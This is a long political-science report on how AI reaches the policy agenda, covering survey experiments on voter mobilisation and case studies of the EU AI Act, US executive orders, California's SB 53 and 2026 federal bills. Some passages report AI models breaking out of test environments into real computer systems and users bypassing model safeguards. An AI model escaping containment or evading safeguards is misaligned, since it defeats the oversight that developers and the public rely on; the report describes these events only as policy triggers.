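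Public worry does not appear to be the main cause of AI laws. Americans are among the most worried about AI and South Koreans among the least, yet South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law in December 2024, while Congress still had not passed a major one by early 2026. The Korean law promotes the industry as well as regulating it, which may have made it easier to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released and most voters had any reason to think about AI.

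## Experiments on what makes voters and legislators engage with AI

Unlike polls, experiments can help show whether more people would base their vote on AI if politicians talked about it more. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups, so any later difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the messages.

### Political speeches about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to explain why party leaders had said so little about AI. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. A comparison group of about 3,300 read nothing, while everyone else read one short speech by a fictional politician.

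In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech contained both predictions and both promises. None of the speeches mentioned loss of control or other dangers of the most capable systems, so the experiment mainly tests responses to AI as an economic issue.

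The researchers then asked people whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each speech changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
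|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

Most people held these views without knowing much about the technology. When asked to choose between three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, 24% chose the right one, less than the one third expected from random guessing. The speeches had no lasting effect on policy views. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later found no remaining differences between the groups.

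### Whether talk about AI puts voters off

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, which would give politicians a reason to avoid the subject. On average, the three speeches lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 2 points. But the whole drop came from the optimistic and balanced speeches, and the pessimistic speech had no clear effect. The petition to protect workers lost the most support after the optimistic speech, which isn't surprising, since people had just read that AI would create better jobs. The balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition.

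The results suggest that reassurance and even-handedness put some people off, while a warning about jobs had little effect overall. The warning may have mobilised some groups, raising willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people who were not in work, education or training. These groups probably overlap a lot, since many people outside work are retired, and the researchers tested so many groups that some differences would appear by chance. If the effect is real, it suggests that a threat to other people's jobs can move people.

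The drop was also clear only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy, the drops were 1 to 3 points and could be due to chance. But the differences between countries were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that Americans react differently.

The experiment also leaves out much of what happens when an issue becomes political. Each person read one speech by a politician with no stated party, so it could not measure the effect of party cues, which mattered a lot for climate change.

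The results still give politicians a reason not to bother with AI, though not a reason to avoid it. A politician who warned voters about jobs could raise demand for action by almost 7 points, but only briefly and without gaining signatures. Chueri and Törnberg found that many parties already make optimistic speeches about AI and work. If those speeches affect voters as the one in the experiment did, they slightly reduce the pressure on governments to act.

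### From saying to signing

Across all the groups, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only 320, just under 3%, did. This was partly because the polling company did not allow a link to Change.org right after the question, so people had to wait until the end of the survey for it.

People who liked AI seem to have been the least likely to sign a petition after saying they were willing to. In the comparison group, about 27% of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the real signatures. The balanced petition received 52% and the pessimistic one 36%.

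*Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), the study's registered plan, proposed matching signatures to questionnaires by when each was submitted. The researchers could not trace signatures to speeches, so nobody knows whether any speech changed what people did. Even perfect tracing would probably not have helped much. If 45% of one group and 42% of another intend to sign, and one in fifteen follows through, then 3.0% and 2.8% will sign. In a group the size of the one that read the optimistic speech, that is a difference of five or six signatures, too few to distinguish from chance.

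Battiston and colleagues also calculate that a 3% signing rate would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That estimate is too high, because the survey participants were paid, had just spent about fifteen minutes on the subject and had a link in front of them.

If people overstate their willingness to act by the same amount in every group, comparing the groups still shows which message made them more willing. But a message that changes what people think may not be the one that gets them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on subjects that included facial recognition and banks' funding of fossil fuels. A comparison group discussed something unrelated. Signing required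 a name and an email address, and people could do it soon after the conversation. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across fifteen versions in the earlier study and eight in the later one, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Fact-heavy conversations were among the best at changing minds but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best version. With so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. But the effects of the balanced speech about AI similarly differed, as it raised demand for intervention while lowering willingness to sign.

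Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. This matters for AI because most people already support some rules, and an experiment that measures only opinions can't show how to get them to act. Even signing a petition takes less effort than calling a legislator and requires no sacrifice, whereas a voter who switches parties over AI has to care more about it than about other issues.

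### Whether results from 2024 still hold

The survey ended the day before the US presidential election of November 2024, and its premise that candidates were silent about AI is now out of date, since candidates in 2026 were discussing at least data centres. The drop in willingness to sign came mainly from the roughly 29% of the sample who had given no clear view of AI's effect on jobs. If many of them have since made up their minds, an optimistic speech would probably discourage fewer people from signing today.

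Public demand for AI rules has lasted. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Germany. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China. It was weaker among people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs, who are overrepresented among politicians.

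A message about AI's benefits can still weaken demand for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive account of AI's effect on the environment, which made them less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI. The optimistic speech, which was on a different subject, had a similar effect.

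Party politics could change the results most. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan before it became polarised. Voters may not have polarised, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. If they do, a speaker's party could matter more than whether the speech is optimistic or pessimistic.

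### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared six dangers of AI that a politician could talk about: job loss, harm to children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. In October 2025, the study tested three messages about each danger on 1,063 Americans, using maxdiff, the method behind Blue Rose's ranking of issues. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

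Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

Maxdiff can only rank messages against one another, so one of the eighteen would have come top even if none of them could get anybody to act. The study had no comparison group and did not record whether anyone acted. It also tested only three messages per theme, which is very few. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, the middle of the scale. Better-written messages about extinction might also score higher.

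Participants in the study's focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss may therefore be the AI danger people care about most, but not one they expect politicians to solve. That would help explain why the pessimistic speech made people want intervention but did not lead more of them to sign.

Campaign organisations co-wrote the study to find ways to mobilise the public. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. An earlier Seismic survey had suggested focusing on jobs and relationships, so the test supported a strategy they already favoured. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and write that warnings about it moved them to act, so the low score for extinction was not a convenient result for them.

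Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All of this is plausible, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which warnings about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophes and no less concerned about AI's current harms. This weakens the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. Such talk could still displace present problems in newspapers and parliaments, which can only deal with a limited number of issues at once.

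The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% at a public event on the subject at Harvard University, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The attendees chose to come, and there was no comparison group, so the wider public would probably react less. Both results are compatible with extinction ranking last in the message test, because people can accept that a danger is real and still see nothing useful to do about it.

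### Making a distant danger feel close

If abstract dangers fail to engage people because they seem remote, a message that makes them personal should work better. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, though not on AI policy. They built a system that uses details of a person's life to start a story about a possible future, which the person then continues with suggestions from an AI model. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

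Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on policy views varied much more. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and was not clearly higher than among people who had written about something unrelated.

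Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarised. They also used more detailed questions about satellites, which may explain some of the difference. People who knew little about a subject generally reacted more strongly. Personal stories about AI should therefore change more minds while the subject is new to people and the parties have not yet divided over it.

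Climate change is an older and more divisive issue than AI, and personal messages about it can be no more persuasive than facts. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from an imaginary person or child living in the future. Compared with the report, the letters changed support for climate policy by no more than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and they did not make people more willing to give a bonus payment to a reforestation charity. Because everyone read one or the other, the experiment can't show whether either worked better than nothing.

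### Emails to state legislators

Legislators can act on AI before voters demand it, so what gets their attention also matters. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest gave only the organisation's background. According to The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers measured clicks on links to further material, and registrations and attendance for a webinar.

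Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% compared with the background email. The researchers treat the two approaches as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the background email, about 64 would respond to expert information and 67 to a story.

Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic and technological competition, so advocates don't seem to need to describe AI as a race to interest legislators. That framing has also had little effect on the public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early experiment on competition between the two countries, found that most of the messages it tested hardly changed Americans' preferences.

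The experiment suggests that many legislators' offices were willing to learn about AI when someone offered to explain it, so such offers could shorten the recognition lag. The emails had more effect in states with less AI experience and in states with more professional legislatures, which usually have more staff and longer sessions. States have passed many more AI laws since then, so the same email might get a weaker response today.

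However, clicks are poor evidence about the decision lag. A staff member may have clicked without telling the legislator, and an opponent of regulation might click to see what the other side was planning. A story that attracts attention can even reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could make state legislators less supportive of early childcare policies.

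The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a measure closer to a vote: whether a briefing changed a legislator's position on a bill. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes preparing briefings on 16 real bills while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. About 75 legislators each received briefings on four of the bills, chosen at random. The same design would work for AI bills, and it would show whether better-informed legislators are more likely to support a bill or simply have better reasons to oppose it.

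## Case studies of events that moved AI up the political agenda

Researchers can't assign AI accidents at random, the way they can choose at random which legislators get an email. To judge whether a real event changed policy, political scientists use process tracing, which means reconstructing who decided what, in what order, and what they knew at the time.

An event probably didn't cause a decision that officials had already scheduled. The best evidence that an event mattered is often a draft law whose wording changed afterwards to address it. Politicians' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because politicians cite vivid events to support bills they already favoured.

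A letter in which a senator cites an incident is weaker evidence that the incident led the senator to back a bill than a clause the senator adds about exactly what went wrong. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that the incident did or didn't matter. The letter might appear 90% of the time if the incident mattered and 60% of the time if it didn't, so by Bayes' rule it raises the chance that the incident mattered from 50% to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. The clause might appear 60% of the time if the incident mattered and 10% if it didn't, so it would raise the chance from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%.

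### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published a strategy for AI in April 2018 and appointed a group of experts that June. In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office. She produced only a discussion paper in that time, and the proposal followed on 21 April 2021. It would ban a few uses of AI, such as public authorities scoring citizens' behaviour, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. No AI disaster had occurred by then, and ChatGPT was released nineteen months later.

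This proposal is the strongest evidence that politics does not simply trail the technology, because neither public alarm nor a focusing event can explain it.

But the early start created a problem, because the proposal regulated AI according to its use and a general-purpose model has no single use. France suggested duties for such models in May 2022, while chairing the talks between member states. The member states agreed on their position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT came out and too soon to reflect it. They left the Commission to decide the details of any duties for general-purpose AI later.

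The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, put duties for developers of general-purpose models into the law itself. They would have to assess and reduce risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. The final deal, in December 2023, set lighter duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test for dangers and report serious incidents.

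ChatGPT therefore changed the content of a law that would have existed anyway. It was only partly responsible for the changes, since the French draft shows that officials had noticed the gap before its release, and Parliament often asks for stricter rules than member states do. Commercial success also created opposition. In November 2023, France and Germany, which had promising AI companies of their own, argued along with Italy that codes of conduct should replace binding rules for the underlying models. They didn't succeed, but they came close enough to put the whole law in doubt for some weeks.

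The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were supposed to start in stages. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models began on time in 2025, although the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, the core of its 2021 proposal, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026, negotiators agreed that these rules would start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Hiring software will thus come under the rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

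Kingdon's theory explains the 2023 change well. A bill was already open for amendment when the problem became obvious, so legislators could add a chapter instead of starting again. The postponement looks more like the negative feedback that Baumgartner and Jones described, because companies and governments pushed back once the rules came close to applying. Downs expected programmes to outlast the alarm that produced them, and this one has so far, though in a weaker form.

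### The United States after ChatGPT

American officials reacted to ChatGPT within about five months of its release. The White House summoned the heads of AI companies on 4 May 2023, and on 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments.

President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require, within 90 days, that companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations report the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, a White House official, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. The White House had already been working on AI for months when the film came out in July, so the film can't have started the process.

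The order relied on a law from 1950, so Biden didn't need a vote in Congress. That made it quick to issue and to undo. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

Congress was slower. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023 and published a "roadmap" in May 2024, but no comprehensive bill followed. Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, eleven months after senators introduced it. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Few politicians wanted to oppose the bill after teenage victims described what had happened to them, but there were no comparable victims to describe the dangers of the most capable models.

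The fastest response was to fake phone calls. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the restrictions in a 1991 law applied to AI voices in automated calls. The agency could act this quickly because it already had the legal power and had opened an inquiry into the subject the previous November. Of all the events since ChatGPT, this one comes closest to a textbook focusing event because it was sudden, the public and officials learned of it at the same time, and a solution was already available.

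The attempts to block state AI laws were a reaction to the laws themselves, not to an AI incident. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in December with a defence bill and failed, and Trump then ordered government lawyers to challenge state laws in court. This backlash against AI regulation came before Congress had passed much of its own.

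### California's two bills

In California, a failed proposal led to a law without a disaster in between. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order on generative AI in September 2023, and State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm.

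Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

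SB 53 was easier to pass than SB 1047 partly because it required less. A supporter of SB 1047 could call that a failure, since companies mostly have to disclose what they do rather than meet a state standard. But when the AI break-ins of summer 2026 made rules about such incidents look necessary, California's rule in SB 53 had already applied for more than six months, and the European duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year.

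Baumgartner and Jones would expect such a move from Washington to Sacramento. Downs's theory fits this case less well. Federal interest did weaken after 2023, as it predicts, but specialists had kept working on the proposal, so California was able to pass its law in 2025 without a new wave of alarm.

### Warnings that changed little

Listing only the events that led to laws makes events look more powerful than they are. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused and no government forced a pause. The letter did prompt twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act to reply that they shared some of its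 concerns, two months before Parliament adopted its stricter text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had revoked Biden's safety rules on the day DeepSeek released it, so the release does not explain that decision. It probably strengthened the view of AI as a race, but Congress passed no law on advanced AI in response.

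Well-known researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before, including Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023) and Jan Leike (OpenAI, 2024). Neither departure led to a federal bill that came close to passing. A similar resignation in September 2026 had much more visible effects, which suggests timing mattered more than the message.

### Mythos and the first federal steps of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but at first refused to release it publicly, because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the model partly inspired a draft executive order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from. On 2 June, however, he signed an order that invited companies to let the government examine their most powerful models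 for up to 30 days before release.

The order followed Mythos by eight weeks and dealt mainly with cybersecurity, the danger that Mythos had made obvious. This match is good evidence that the two were connected, but the abandoned draft shows that Mythos alone did not determine the response. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that it gave the government no power to approve or block a release.

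The government already had other powers it could use without a new law. Later in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had bypassed their safeguards. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks. In this case, officials stopped the use of an advanced model within weeks, although Congress had failed for three years to agree on when they should do so.

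The White House finished the rules for the 30-day review in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it still had not published them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If companies treat a voluntary review as compulsory, perhaps because they remember what happened to Anthropic in June, the decision lag is shorter than it appears from the list of laws. It is also harder to measure, because outsiders cannot check the rules.

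### The summer incidents and the September bills

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems, including Hugging Face's. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

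Congress appeared to respond at once, but senators had begun this work before the resignation. Two days after the posts, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, and few bills get that far in two days. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had worked together on AI since 2023, and the bill they now asked the Senate to vote on dated from September 2025. These dates don't support the stronger claim in The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), which credited the resignation with uniting three senators behind one piece of legislation, something ten years of hearings had not done.

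Their letter to Senate leaders did cite the incidents, saying that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is the weaker kind of evidence, a new argument for an old bill. The same is true of the first FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, audits and incident reports for the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates it to 23 July, a week before Anthropic's announcement and too close to OpenAI's for the sponsors to have written it in response.

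The incidents and the resignation mostly revived existing proposals, as Kingdon would expect, but didn't bring any of them to a vote. The proposals had some support in Congress, but its leaders would not make time for them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither these nor Hawley's bill had a date for a vote. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election.

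### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September, six days after Coxon's posts, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Fifteen days later, he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors to check them, and have a committee of each board read the auditors' reports. The accord said it might "make sense to codify these steps" into law eventually, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

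The administration remained reluctant to regulate AI. On the day he signed, Trump also said that the government would not support "guardrails", and he called the accord only "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

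On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House saw AI at least partly as a security problem. An official who works mainly on foreign threats is likely to notice hacking and Chinese competition before layoffs. In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the country far behind China, but later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed "robust regulation".

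The midterm elections may also explain the shift, since most voters wanted rules for AI and the accord came five weeks before they voted. But the task force set deadlines on 3 December, after the elections, which counts against a purely electoral motive. The six companies are to hire auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. However, Democrats had won control of Congress by 3 December, which gave the White House a new reason to show progress before they took over.

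The accord remains voluntary (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The decision lag, as defined here, has not ended.

### Talks with China

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The summer's incidents probably helped put this on the agenda, since the subject matches them closely. But the two countries had begun discussing AI earlier. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

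Trump played down the new agreement a few days later, saying he hadn't wanted to do anything with China, because the United States was ahead. After the presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but didn't say what these would be. An incident channel is useful if an AI system gets into another country's networks and somebody has to explain quickly that it wasn't an attack, but the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

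### Data-centre limits

Opposition to data centres began before the incidents, though they may have added to it. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, four months before Mythos, and legislators in New York and other states introduced moratorium bills early in 2026. A Gallup poll published before the July disclosures found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area.

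Complaints built up slowly, without a single trigger, as companies announced one project after another and each alarmed the people nearby. Kingdon's problem stream allows for this kind of build-up, but Birkland's theory of sudden events does little to explain it. At the September meeting, Trump said the companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular", but the town-by-town votes in November suggest otherwise.

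Sanders wanted a moratorium partly to slow AI until politics could catch up, whereas many local opponents mainly wanted lower bills. A national pause would serve both aims, which may be why it attracts people who agree on little else. Local limits would probably move many data centres elsewhere without much slowing the development of the most capable systems.

### Three bills in December

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most capable AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Republican leaders had tried to ban only a year earlier.

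| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Democratic sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Democratic sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, liability for what models do to third parties, possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Two Democrats and a Republican |

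The two versions of the FRONTIER Act can be compared in the same way as the European drafts. In July, its sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a "patchwork" of state ones. The December version would not override stronger state laws. It currently lacks the support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version, though Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, says they are still talking. Both the summer's incidents and an election that Democrats won came between the two versions, but the loss of Obernolte's support suggests that party politics explains a good part of the change.

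The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start eighteen months after the law passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, two years after the incidents that helped inspire the bill. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold during those eighteen months.

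All three bills could be delayed because legislators have other demands on their time. That same week, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China, and legislators planned more hearings. These hearings are also about AI, in a sense, so a count of witnesses would show rising attention to AI even if the safety bills were delayed.

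### How long the lags were

The table gives lags in completed months and dates each rule from the day its first requirement took effect. A negative lag means officials were already working on the subject before the event.

| Rule | Trigger | Official attention | Proposal | Rule applied | Recognition lag | Decision lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first bans | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Apr 2018 | Apr 2021 | Feb 2025 | −55 | 81 |
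| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | May 2022 | May 2022 | Aug 2025 | −6 | 38 |
| US safety-test reports | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | May 2023 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 (revoked Jan 2025) | 5 | 8 |
| US ruling on AI voices in calls | Fake Biden call, Jan 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | Feb 2024 | −2 | 2 |
| California's SB 53 | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Sep 2023 | Feb 2024 | Jan 2026 | 9 | 27 |
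| Federal law on advanced AI | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | May 2023 | Sep 2023 | None by Dec 2026 | 5 | Over 43 |
| The same, counted from Mythos | Mythos, Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jul 2026 | None by Dec 2026 | 1 | Over 6 |

Every recognition lag in the table is nine months or less, compared with nine years or more for climate change. The difference is partly due to the choice of trigger, since counting from researchers' first warnings about AI would add decades. But officials in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento do seem to have noticed the technology soon after the public could use it.

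The decision lags vary far more, from two months to nearly seven years, and the size of the event explains little of this. One fake phone call in New Hampshire led to a binding ruling in eighteen days, while AI agents breaking into real companies led to a voluntary accord. The lag depended on who had to agree. The FCC and President Biden used existing laws, while new laws in California and the EU took more than two years. Officials can also move quickly if a remedy is ready. In December 2026, the National Security Agency was able to call for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography within days of new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic because replacement standards had existed since 2024.

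Institutional friction therefore explains Congress's delay better than ignorance does, and Kingdon's theory best explains which proposals were considered after an event. Punctuated equilibrium has not yet been fully tested. On that theory, four years of hearings, accords and stalled bills have built up pressure that a fairly small event could release. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have three drafts to choose from, but the Republican president can veto any of them, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

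## Lobbying records and advocates' accounts: who gains from attention or from delay

Any of the December bills needs time on the legislative calendar, a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature to become law. A company that prefers light rules has an easier task, because it only has to block one of these steps. Disclosure records in Washington and Brussels show how much companies and their opponents spend on influencing politicians, but they contain much less information about what the money achieves.

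### Lobbyists in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. In the first half of the year, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Older companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in those six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

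Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) puts total spending on AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. That figure can only be approximate, because companies report a single quarterly total that covers every subject they lobby on. Meta's total, for example, also includes lobbying on privacy and children's safety.

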